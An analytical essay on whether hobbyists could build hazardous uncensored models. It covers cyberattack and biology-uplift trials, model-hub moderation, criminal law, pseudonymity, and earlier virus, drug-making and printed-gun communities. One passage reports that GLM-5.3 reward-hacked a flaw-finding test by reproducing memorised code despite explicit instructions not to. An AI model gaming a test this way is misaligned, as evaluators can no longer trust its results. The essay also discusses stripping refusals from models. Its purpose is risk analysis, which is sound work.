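When the real test is slow, people look for a faster one. Makers of uncensored models often advertise a refusal count, such as three refusals in 100 test requests. A program can compute the count quickly, so makers can go through many rounds of changing and retesting a model. The count is a reasonable measure of willingness, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that answered every request with confident nonsense would get a perfect score.

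A model that doesn't refuse to attempt cyberattacks may still fail at most of them, as GLM-5.3 did. In October 2026 Irregular, an AI security research company, published the results of testing it on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model refused none of them but completed only three, even though Irregular counted any attack that succeeded at least once. This was still the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

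Correct answers can also mislead. Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. A review found that remembering the code from training had helped the model in roughly 80% of its successful runs. A model that remembers the original can look for what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

No rule forbade this, but in separate tests the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite explicit instructions not to, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the desired result in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. The company warned that tests measuring only success could miss such violations, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

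Z.AI had looked for reward hacking during training and tried to prevent it. A hobbyist leaderboard built from public code would have the same weakness, and cutting off the model's internet access wouldn't help, because the memorised code is in the parameters. Hobbyists who kept the highest-scoring fine-tune might just be selecting the one that had memorised the most. Irregular found the problem by examining how the model had reached its answers. Hobbyists could do the same, but it takes far longer than reading a score, and code is supposed to be one of the easier things to check.

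Buyers in criminal markets have faced a cruder version of the problem. Since 2023, sellers have advertised chatbots supposedly made for fraud and malware. Security researchers have concluded that some were renamed commercial models and that others were probably scams with no working product. Buyers who have to pay before testing can't compare the products, and they can't easily report a scam to the police.

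Someone who received a chatbot for writing scam emails could judge it by reading the emails. A fake biological weapons model would be easier to pass off, because the customer might work for months before discovering that the advice was wrong, and might then blame their own technique. If models were free to download and open to public comment, users could easily report one that didn't run, but they would be much less likely to catch one that gave wrong answers about biology.

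### What happened when novices used language models

Two trials published in February 2026 tested whether language models help beginners with biology, and at first sight they disagree.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on written questions and computer tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Ten novices had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and answered many written questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one long programming task each, with up to 13 hours for the hardest.

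Novices with only the internet answered about 5% of questions correctly, and those with AI models answered over 17% correctly. Zhang and colleagues describe the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about 3.5 times as high. On a set of practical virology questions, novices with AI averaged 28%, compared with 22% for experts without it, although the experts had at most 30 minutes per question.

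AI made no clear difference to a long virology task, on which the internet-only group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. Participants received the main scientific paper they needed for this task, so much of the models' usual benefit may come from finding the right source. The comparison is less reliable because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

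Hong and colleagues' trial used many of the same models in a real laboratory and found no significant gain in finishing the core tasks. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

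Experts and skilled forecasters had expected a much bigger effect. On average, they predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish the core tasks, but only a handful of people in either group did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. Respondents also thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

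An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave a smaller task to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had to alter bacteria to produce a test peptide, with or without help from a model. Those with a model did somewhat better, but ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

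### Why the two kinds of test disagreed

Both of the larger trials used leading models from mid-2025, so a difference in the models explains little of the gap.

A mistake in a laboratory procedure can ruin the steps that follow, whereas a wrong answer on a written test doesn't affect the next question. If a procedure depends on five decisions and each has a 60% chance of being right, all five will be right only 8% of the time. A model can therefore raise people's scores on individual questions a good deal without helping many more of them complete the procedure.

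Beginners also have trouble getting good answers and recognising bad ones. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the questions in most biology tests, using technical terms a novice may not know. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

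Many people saw the laboratory result as evidence that the real barrier is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that bad advice had mattered more than it first seemed.

Their clearest example is a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA and joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 completed the task, which looked like a failure of technique. However, many had requested extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was as high as 41%. These 29 were probably more capable than average, so the others might not have done as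 well even with good advice.

Although choosing the pieces required no manual skill and participants could get a genetic readout of their finished DNA within 24 hours, many still had the wrong plan after eight weeks. A quick test can show that something failed without showing why, and a novice may then ask the same model for an explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

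Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that people rely too much on lab inexperience as a safeguard. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no manual describes. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

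If so, the trial may be too reassuring about what a patient individual could do. People trying to improve a biology model would also need the slower skills to work out whether a failure came from the model, the materials or the person doing the experiment. A community might find someone who could do this, but the trial couldn't test that because its participants were not allowed to message anyone or post questions on forums.

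### Whether a reliable model makes checking unnecessary

A beginner might be able to follow a good enough model's advice without being able to verify it. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so some of their own judgement was making their results worse.

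Longer procedures require a more reliable model. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, and one wrong instruction ruins the result. Advice that is right 80% of the time at each step gives about a 1% chance of success. At 95% the chance is 36%, and at 99% it is 82%. Jia and colleagues say that many procedures tolerate a fair amount of user error, which would raise these chances. Even so, the last few percentage points of reliability make a large difference, and a model could go from nearly useless to quite useful for an unskilled person within a release or two.

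Models had not reached that level across laboratory work by autumn 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met a little over 40% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. This is a harsh test of whether a model could guide a novice, because following a known procedure is easier than choosing the next step in original research. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed, but a beginner wouldn't know what hint to give.

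OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw experimental data. The tasks include failed experiments and ambiguous images, which tests based on published charts may leave out. A novice without an expert to ask would depend on a model to help interpret such results.

Improvements in the advice that closed models give tend to reach open-weight models some months later. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A weakness that novices run into with today's closed models may therefore be gone from the open-weight models they can download a year later.

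Someone who gives up checking results also has to trust their particular copy of the model. A developer's test results apply to the version it tested, not to a copy whose refusals somebody has removed. Somebody could also deliberately alter a model to give wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may stop misuse better than refusals, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere while a wrong answer wastes their effort. A user who can't check the model's advice has little defence against such answers.

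If an ordinary open-weight model became reliable enough for a novice to follow without checking its answers, hobbyists would have little reason to build a hazardous fine-tune, since a general uncensored version would be enough. Slow laboratory feedback would still hold back amateurs trying to improve a model themselves, but it would have much less effect on those who rely on large developers to release better ones.

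## Hosts, law, stigma and anonymity

Even people who could test a hazardous fine-tune would need somewhere to publish it, and each contributor would have to decide whether helping was worth the risk. People who made models for Civitai had a permissive host and little to lose. Someone training a weapons model would have a harder time finding a host and would have more to lose, though the size of both differences depends on how hosts enforce their rules and how police enforce the law.

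### How Hugging Face came to have rules

Hugging Face's rules matter more than any other hub's because of its size. It had hardly any at first, and its May 2021 terms barred unlawful or misleading content and let staff remove anything they found concerning.

GPT-4chan, the model that imitated 4chan's most hateful users, tested those terms a year later. Its maker, Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it in a browser. According to Gorwa and Veale, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded after three days that he disliked the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version. Staff later blocked access completely, and one anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool".

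Kilcher had advertised his model in a video, and prominent researchers were condemning it. A similar model with no publicity might well have stayed up, since the company had only a small staff and no content policy to apply.

A policy followed in August 2022, but it offered only a public discussion for models. In June 2023 the company extended one list of restrictions to everything on the site. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent the central value and committed the company to intervening in disputes between users and model owners only when necessary. The list covered code designed to damage or break into computers and content promoting "high-risk activities", such as weapons development, so a page openly offering a biological weapons model would have broken the rules from then on.

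Hugging Face staff have milder options than removal. *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes a case-by-case approach that starts when users flag a model. The company can show the model less prominently, ask the owner to restrict who downloads it, ask the owner to make it private, or disable access. An owner who restricts downloads can require visitors to accept conditions and share their contact details. This requirement is a trivial obstacle for a fiction writer, but it may deter someone who wants help with a weapon and doesn't want to be identified.

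### The model that came down and the ones that stayed

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an uncensored version of GLM-5.3 whose maker had explicitly marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found in November that the site still hosted other models marketed for attacks, as well as several uncensored models from the same maker. One of these was another version of GLM-5.3, which visitors could download after accepting conditions. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

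The policy's wording may explain this. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a copy of the clauses from May 2026, lists content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. If the test is what a model was designed to do, a model that answers every question is not obviously a hacking tool, even if it answers questions about hacking. A model whose title advertises attacks is easier to classify. But that would not explain why other models with similar descriptions stayed up. Staff may have acted only on the one that somebody reported.

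If labels matter this much, makers might easily avoid removal by describing a hazardous fine-tune as a research model and leaving out its purpose. But strangers looking for the model would then have trouble finding it.

The rules do cover some risks more broadly. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a duty to take steps, before uploading, to minimise the risk that others could use the content to generate child abuse or pro-terror material. The site lists this duty under Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone. This duty is much stricter than a ban on content designed to cause harm, because it covers what others could do with the content. If it applied to weapons, it could cover a general uncensored model whose maker had never thought about them.

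Enforcement has been weak even where there are clear victims. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site undressed a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% had any moderation. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes reports of harmful uploads and the company's assurance that it removes models that break its rules.

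Experts disagree about how much hosting matters. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from distributing such models to everyone. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same article, adds that Woodward considers the models useful for defenders investigating flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not justify the risk. Weidmann claims that most demand comes from legitimate research, which is hard to reconcile with the many model pages advertising role-play and stories. It would be more convincing to claim that most demand is harmless.

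Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang promised that it would keep supporting open models from every developer, and said that Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. A company of Nvidia's size has more to lose from a scandal than an independent start-up, and more money for moderators. But Nvidia also sells the chips people use to run open models, so it benefits when more of those models are available. The October removal came a month after the announcement, and that is too little evidence to say that the deal changed anything.

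### Other ways a host can decide

GitHub has dealt with dangerous software for longer. In 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's email server. Hackers were already using those flaws in attacks. Security researchers protested. They routinely publish such code once a fix is available, partly to build their reputations. Some suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner, Microsoft. According to Gorwa and Veale, GitHub first drafted a rule against tools that supported active attacks, then adopted a narrower one after consulting users.

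GitHub now allows research into malware and software flaws, and assumes that people publish it with good intentions. In rare cases of widespread abuse, it may restrict a particular file to disrupt an attack. Its rules for AI tools are stricter about child abuse imagery, violent extremist propaganda and sexual images of people who have not consented. GitHub considers how a project's maker has configured and marketed it when deciding whether it breaks these rules.

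The security researchers could publicly defend their work, under their own names, as protecting people. Makers of cyber models could use much of the same defence. People making a biological weapons model would struggle to find a respected profession willing to argue for hosting it, even if some biologists wanted models to refuse fewer requests.

A model's licence can give a host another reason to remove it. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing, citing a ban on political use in the licence of the underlying project. A host could similarly remove a hazardous fine-tune if its base model's licence prohibited weapons work. But many of the Qwen models that hobbyists favour have a standard open-source licence with no such limits, so a host would usually need to rely on its own rules.

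### Where Civitai's users went

Civitai had been a tolerant host, but in 2025 it tightened its rules. It banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and content depicting self-harm, stopped people earning money from images of real people, and made those images harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the changes to pressure from card payment companies.

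They did not save its access to card payments. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its card processor and had to suspend card payments from 23 May, so users could no longer buy its currency or start memberships by card. Civitai then banned all models of real people, a decision it also attributed partly to new AI rules in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a competing site made similar changes for the same commercial reason but called them temporary.

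Civitai's users had begun organising on Discord before the ban. They downloaded threatened models and copied them to Hugging Face, some using a program that uploaded files in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of these copies and reports that the Discord channel had hundreds of members. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 such models, so Hugging Face held about one in ten of them at most, unless the reporter missed many. Other copies may have gone elsewhere or stayed on people's computers.

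The archivists gave the copies bland names, so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity. Visitors had to know about a separate website that listed each deleted model's new location. This kept the files available to people who already wanted them, but casual visitors would no longer come across them, and the makers lost the ratings and comments on their old pages. Copying finished models also takes much less cooperation than making better ones. The archive therefore shows that a banned collection can survive, but it doesn't show that the community kept improving it.

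Hugging Face's rules did not clearly require it to delete the copies. Its 2023 list included content published without its subjects' consent, but 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in the 2025 policy. The site prohibited nonconsensual sexual content, but a model that could produce it could also produce ordinary portraits. A fine-tune that could help either a vaccine researcher or an attacker would pose a similar problem.

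Some fans of uncensored language models are preparing for removals that have not happened. PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, describes an archive that admits members by application or invitation and gives them extra credit for storing a model when only one copy exists. At the end of November 2026, the archive listed 33 entries, 23 of them uncensored. All the original pages were still on Hugging Face, without restrictions. The archive is tiny, but it would already be running if the models were purged, and repackaged copies elsewhere would also help keep them available.

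Cutting off payments can hurt a host that sells memberships and images. It would do much less harm to volunteers who give files away, unless they depend on a site that could not pay its bills without card payments.

### What the criminal law covers

Few statutes on weapons or hacking mention AI models, so lawyers have to apply older offences. Most of these offences depend on the accused's state of mind, so two people could publish identical files and only one would be committing a crime. British and American law illustrate the main types.

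| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | A general uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons law, 18 U.S.C. § 175 | Developing or possessing an agent or toxin as a weapon, or helping a state or organisation do so | Knowledge | Very unlikely without known help to a weapons effort |
| US weapons instruction law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information about weapons of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a federal violent crime, or knowledge that a recipient plans one | Unlikely |
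| US material support law, 18 U.S.C. § 2339A | Providing resources or expertise for listed terrorist crimes | Knowledge or intent that they be used for such a crime | Unlikely |
| UK Terrorism Act 2000, section 54 | Providing instruction in making or using biological and other weapons | No terrorist intent needed, but a defence for people with a wholly different purpose | Unlikely, and untested |
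| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 3A | Making or supplying tools for computer crime | Intent, or for suppliers a belief that criminal use is likely | Uncertain for suppliers |
| UK child abuse image-generator offence | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for such images | No intent to produce images needed | No, unless someone made or adapted it for that use |

The American weapons laws would be hard to apply to a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals so that it will write horror stories. The hobbyist knows that a stranger might misuse the file, but not that a particular recipient will. A hobbyist who sent the same file to someone they knew was planning an attack could be guilty under the instruction or material support law. Avoiding the subject might not protect them, because American courts can treat deliberate blindness to an obvious fact as knowledge.

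The Supreme Court has been reluctant to treat providing a general service as aiding those who misuse it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), it rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use platforms open to everyone. That was a civil case about companies, but the reasoning would help the defense of a person who published a general model for anyone to download. It would help less if the person had trained the model to assist with weapons and advertised it to extremists.

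British law on weapons instruction is stricter because the prosecution does not have to begin by proving a terrorist purpose, only that the defendant made instruction available to the public. A defendant who can point to evidence of a wholly different purpose has a defence, which the prosecution must then disprove. This defence might cover a provocateur making a political point. It is unclear whether publishing a model counts as providing instruction, since the file contains no readable text and the model produces text only when prompted. Publishing a model together with a guide to using it for a weapon would be far riskier legally.

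A hobbyist who intends no harm might come closest to breaking the law on computer crime. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program believing that somebody is likely to use it for a computer crime, with a maximum sentence of two years. Anyone whose program has thousands of downloads might suspect that at least one user is a criminal. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool exists mainly for crime and whether people use it widely for legitimate work. A general model should pass this test more easily than one whose title mentions attacks, though a security tester might also choose such a title.

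The United States has no equally broad offence of supplying hacking tools. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, prosecutors can charge people who cause damage or conspire with those who do, so they would normally need to connect a toolmaker to a crime. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, an international treaty, calls for members to prohibit tools designed or adapted primarily for computer crime when the supplier intends criminal use, but exempts authorised testing.

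The child abuse offence depends instead on what someone made or adapted the tool to do, so a prosecutor need not show that the accused planned to make images. A LoRA could be illegal even if the general image model it modifies is legal. The British government included the offence, with a maximum sentence of five years, in the Crime and Policing Bill, which it introduced in February 2025.

Legislators could create a similar offence for models made or adapted to help with biological weapons. It would cover an openly hazardous fine-tune but not most uncensored models. The law would need exceptions for safety research, because without them OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss might have been illegal to make. Prosecutors would also find purpose harder to prove than in cases of child abuse imagery, because training on virus data has many legitimate uses.

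Hosts have their own obligations, but Gorwa and Veale argue that model hubs fit poorly into European law. The EU's AI Act treats hubs as neither developers nor users of AI, although regulators can order removals. Separate rules require platforms to enforce their own terms proportionately. Company staff therefore make many of the daily decisions.

For most makers of general uncensored models, then, the legal risk seems low. It rises with harmful purpose, specialised training and contact with dangerous users, and a community dedicated to hazardous capabilities would have more of all three.

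### What a pseudonym can and cannot provide

People can build a reputation without revealing who they are. If a maker publishes under the same account name for a year, users can judge the next model by the earlier ones. The maker gets credit and risks losing that reputation by uploading a bad file. A reputation under an account name is enough for many hobbyists, and it can lead to paid work, as it did for the maker of uncensored models whom a company commissioned.

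A publisher's track record also protects users. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public models on the site. Five contained hidden malware, and people downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them. The largest campaign put malware in two supposedly uncensored models. Infected models were a tiny share of the total, but a cautious user still has good reason to prefer a name with a record.

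In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), economists Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick argue that when anyone can discard a bad reputation and return under a new pseudonym, established members have reason to distrust every newcomer. Newcomers then have to earn trust by contributing for a while before they get much back. In a group working on hazardous capabilities, they would have to do that while wondering whether the other members were police.

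Keeping one name also gives investigators more evidence, since each post can reveal something about when a person is awake, what they know or how they write. Suppose a maker values the recognition from a name at b per month, faces a monthly chance p of being identified, and would lose L if identified. Continuing is worthwhile when b is greater than p × L. With invented figures of $50 for b, 0.1% for p and $10,000 for the embarrassment of exposure, the expected loss is $10 a month, so the maker continues. If exposure would mean prison and a ruined career, valued at $1 million, the expected loss becomes $1,000 a month. If police interest also raised p to 1%, the expected loss would be $10,000 a month, and the chance of exposure within three years would be about 30%.

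The maker could reduce this risk by changing names frequently, but would have to start again as a stranger each time. The deepfake programmers with second accounts on GitHub similarly gave up credit for their work.

People can also be prosecuted years later for work they did under a pseudonym. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher known online as MalwareTech, became famous in May 2017 for stopping the WannaCry ransomware outbreak, and reporters soon published his name. That August the FBI arrested him over malware he had helped create years earlier under other names. He pleaded guilty in 2019, and the judge sentenced him to time served. By then he had an admired career to lose, which is typical of the people whose skills a hazardous group would most need.

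Contributors to hazardous work would lose public credit, and the scientists among them could not mention the model to an employer or discuss it at a conference. The few people who could explain why the model gave bad advice would mostly be professionals who would refuse to help and might report the project. Recruiting would be difficult because an advertisement clear enough to attract the right people would also attract moderators and police.

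Secret groups have to limit their size because each new member might expose the others. If each member has an independent 1% chance of being an informer or dangerously careless, a group of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one such person, and a group of 100 has a 63% chance. Oliver and Marwell's formula gives the same odds of finding a willing provider when one person in 100 is willing. A hazardous group that grew large enough to find rare skills would therefore also increase its risk of exposure.

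Condemnation is sometimes part of the appeal. Kilcher released GPT-4chan under his own name and drew a large audience. A provocateur might also enjoy being known for the most offensive biology model, at least under a pseudonym. But announcing such a model brings attention quickly whether or not the model works, so the provocateur has little reason to spend the next year correcting its laboratory advice.

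### Communities under the strongest stigma

Stigma is not enough to prevent communities from forming. Groups have formed to share models for making child sexual abuse imagery, even though most people find the subject abhorrent, major hubs prohibit it, and offenders risk prison and the loss of their families and careers.

David Thiel, Melissa Stroebel and Rebecca Portnoff sampled offender communities for *Generative ML and CSAM* (2023), a study by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety organisation Thorn. Realistic AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the files. Existing groups had adopted the technology almost as soon as Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and the material's share had been growing since then.

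In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery, found that members of one hidden forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a single month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. In July 2024 the charity reported that offenders were also sharing fine-tuned models. This is close to the kind of hidden community that people worry could form around weapons, because members were sharing tools as well as images.

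Police cases show how large these audiences can be and how few people get caught. Europol, the European Union's police agency, announced in 2025 that investigators had shut down a site for sharing child abuse videos, which 1.8 million users had visited in about three years. They had identified 1,393 suspects, or roughly one for every 1,300 users, and arrested 79. Some users will have had several accounts, and more arrests may have followed. The case shows that large demand can persist despite severe penalties when the chance of punishment looks small, although the site was not a community of model makers.

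In a separate case that year, Europol reported 25 arrests and 273 identified suspects connected to a platform for AI-generated material. One man ran the platform and distributed images he had made to people who paid a token amount. Such a platform needs only one person to produce the images, and its customers don't have to help one another.

Stigma and severe laws therefore do not prevent hidden communities from forming when demand is strong enough, but they seem to keep most of the activity off public hubs such as Civitai, where Hawkins and colleagues found no models for photorealistic images of children. Hidden forums attract people who are already looking for them, but not the passing visitors who helped Civitai grow.

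These groups also have advantages that a weapons group would lack. Their members use the material regularly and can judge it immediately. They benefit from the much larger public image community, whose general models and tools need only a small harmful addition. Forums for sharing this material existed long before generative AI, so people interested in the new models already had somewhere to meet.

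The child abuse case therefore shows that revulsion alone can't be relied on to stop a community from forming, but it isn't evidence that a weapons group would grow nearly as large.

A small weapons group might also be harder to find than a group that shares illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation has decades of experience in locating such images and trained analysts who can recognise them. An investigator who came across a private biology model would have to work out what it was for, and might need an expert to tell whether it was dangerous.

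## Earlier hobbyist communities around dangerous knowledge

Amateurs were sharing dangerous material online long before anyone could fine-tune a model. Some wrote computer viruses, some made illegal drugs, and some designed 3D-printable guns. Most don't seem to have wanted to hurt anyone, so their history is a reasonable test of whether hobbyists form communities around dangerous knowledge for other reasons.

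### The virus exchange scene

In the early 1990s, people who wrote computer viruses swapped them on dial-up bulletin boards. The writers later moved to websites and chat channels. Sarah Gordon, a researcher in the antivirus industry, spent years surveying and interviewing virus writers. When she began, probably fewer than 100 people were actively writing viruses.

The Independent's *A virus is not always the product of a sick mind* reports that a researcher who studied virus writers had assumed the typical one was a depraved sociopath. But most of the 60 writers in one of her studies were within the normal range of moral development for their ages. They were volunteers, however, and people don't always behave as well as their questionnaire answers suggest.

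*Virus Writers* (Gordon, 1999) lists motives such as curiosity, political protest, rivalry between groups and the approval of friends. Some people wrote a virus because an antivirus researcher had called them too stupid to do it. One active virus writer told Gordon that anyone who claimed an educational purpose was lying. He had often wondered why he wrote viruses himself, and his best answer was that it was a hobby, like tennis or stamp collecting.

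Status mattered a great deal to virus-writing groups. Computerworld's *VX groups a dying breed* describes how they published electronic magazines with samples of their work, partly to prove that they were better than their rivals. One group, 29A, made the first worm to spread from one mobile phone to another, according to *29A folds* (Martin, 2008). Anyone could see who had done something first, so people could earn credit under a pseudonym.

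Virus writers could run a virus on their own computers to find out quickly whether it copied itself, and by 1999 they commonly tested viruses before releasing them. But Gordon (1996) warned in *Viruses on the Internet* that the collections they traded contained corrupted files, joke programs and other things that were not working viruses, and that sorting them took time and expertise.

Many bulletin boards let people download only if they uploaded new viruses. This solved Olson's problem of people who take without contributing, but it also rewarded quantity. Between October 1993 and May 1999, the number of known viruses grew from about 3,200 to about 30,000, while the number found spreading among ordinary users grew from 71 to about 150, though this second count depends on people reporting infections.

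Few viruses spread, partly because of their low quality and partly because some writers limited who received them. Gordon found that some sent their viruses only to antivirus researchers, and others shared them only within their own groups. Most writers accepted that they shouldn't infect people who hadn't agreed to it. But many posted viruses where anyone could download them, with a notice saying that whoever did so was responsible for what happened next. Hartford said much the same about uncensored language models more than 25 years later.

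Virus writers rarely had trouble finding hosts for their files. Universities and internet providers carried them, sometimes because no law forbade it. In 1995 a security association and several antivirus companies campaigned to remove the virus sites. A year later, Gordon found that the sites had come back. One writer whose college had taken down his page was asking readers to suggest a new host.

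In March 1999 a virus called Melissa reached hundreds of thousands of computers. Police tracked down the man who released it, and several virus-writing sites closed. Their members were furious with whoever was responsible, and Gordon reports that many wiped their hard drives and vowed to lie low. Some objected to infecting strangers' computers, while others mainly seemed to resent the attention.

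Gordon still doubted that the law deterred many virus writers. In a later survey, every respondent said that new laws and sentences wouldn't change what they did. People who had just wiped their hard drives were evidently worried, but arrests may have made existing members cautious without discouraging newcomers. Most writers gave up as they got older, and teenagers who barely remembered the last arrest replaced them.

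Eventually too few new members replaced those who left. 29A seems to have had one active member left when it closed in 2008. Computerworld attributes the decline of the early groups partly to growing legal pressure, and Cluley's *29A virus-writing gang shuts down* mentions that a Russian court had fined a 29A member in 2004. Money probably mattered too. Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) describes how organised criminals and governments took over from teenagers who wanted attention. By then, a skilled virus writer could earn a living from malware or from stopping it.

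Police did not arrest the most dangerous people. In 2004 Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure said they had mostly caught hobbyists and teenagers, whom he called "the easy ones", according to InternetNews' *Cyber Criminals Prove Elusive*. He wanted them to arrest people who wrote viruses for money instead.

Closing a site did not destroy its contents either. *VX Heavens, old-school virus-writing website, raided by police* (Cluley) reported that Ukrainian police seized the server of VX Heavens, a long-running virus site, in March 2012. Its users shared a complete copy, and the site was back the following year, according to iTnews' *VXer site rises after raid*. By then it was more like an archive than the competitive scene of the 1990s.

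### The Hive

The Hive was a public forum about making illegal drugs that ran from 1997 to 2004. O'Neill, in *How the Internet powered a DIY drug revolution*, calls it easily the biggest online community of its kind. Its founder, known as Strike, had written three books on making ecstasy. He also owned a supply shop in Texas that sold chemicals to his readers and brought him $450,000 a year, so every beginner who joined the forum was a possible customer.

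Most members had no such business. Thousands of people from many countries took part, and their interests ranged from chemical theory and personal drug use to organised crime. Some enjoyed teaching. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Schneider, 2003) studied a newsgroup on the same subject and compared it to a free, open university for making drugs.

Members asked questions on the forum and reported the results of their own experiments. A sister site kept an organised archive of the most useful material, along with articles from academic journals, according to WordDisk's *The Hive (website)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The articles saved members a lot of work because professional chemists had already tested much of what they wanted to do.

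Checking a homemade drug was slower and less certain than running a computer virus. The maker could take the drug or sell it, but neither would reliably reveal a harmful impurity. Members of drug-making communities could still finish an attempt, report back and try again far sooner than someone testing a biological weapon could.

Members often wrote as if somebody else had done the chemistry, a thin legal disguise that was widely understood. They also built reputations under their pseudonyms. The user who kept the archive was one of the small group who ran the forum for most of its existence.

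A television programme about the forum led to Strike's arrest and imprisonment, but it also brought in new members, and volunteers kept the forum going without him. His punishment apparently didn't deter them, perhaps because he had sold chemicals through his own business while most of them were anonymous. The forum closed in 2004 because of hosting problems. Much of the archive survives elsewhere, but the people who had answered questions and corrected mistakes lost their meeting place.

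### Printed guns

In May 2013 the American organisation Defense Distributed published files for a 3D-printable gun. The State Department demanded that it take its files down. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and in 2018 the government settled and acknowledged a right to publish such instructions, according to *3D-printed firearm*. The dispute encouraged people to form looser groups whose members were mostly anonymous and often lived outside the United States.

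The best known of these is Deterrence Dispensed, whose founder called himself JStark. *Behind the Mask* (2023), a study by ICSR, a London research centre on radicalisation, says he came to see gun ownership as a human right. He designed a semi-automatic gun with no regulated parts, so people could make it even in countries with strict gun laws. He died in 2021, but the network carried on.

Ideology holds much of this community together, though people also join for the engineering and the jokes. GNET describes how one designer named a part after Everytown, an American gun control group, and another put the group's logo on a design. Everytown sued for copyright infringement. A gun rights organisation paid the defendants' lawyer at first, and a site that hosts gun designs paid later. Everytown and the defendants eventually settled. Few hobbyists can count on that kind of help when they provoke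 a powerful opponent.

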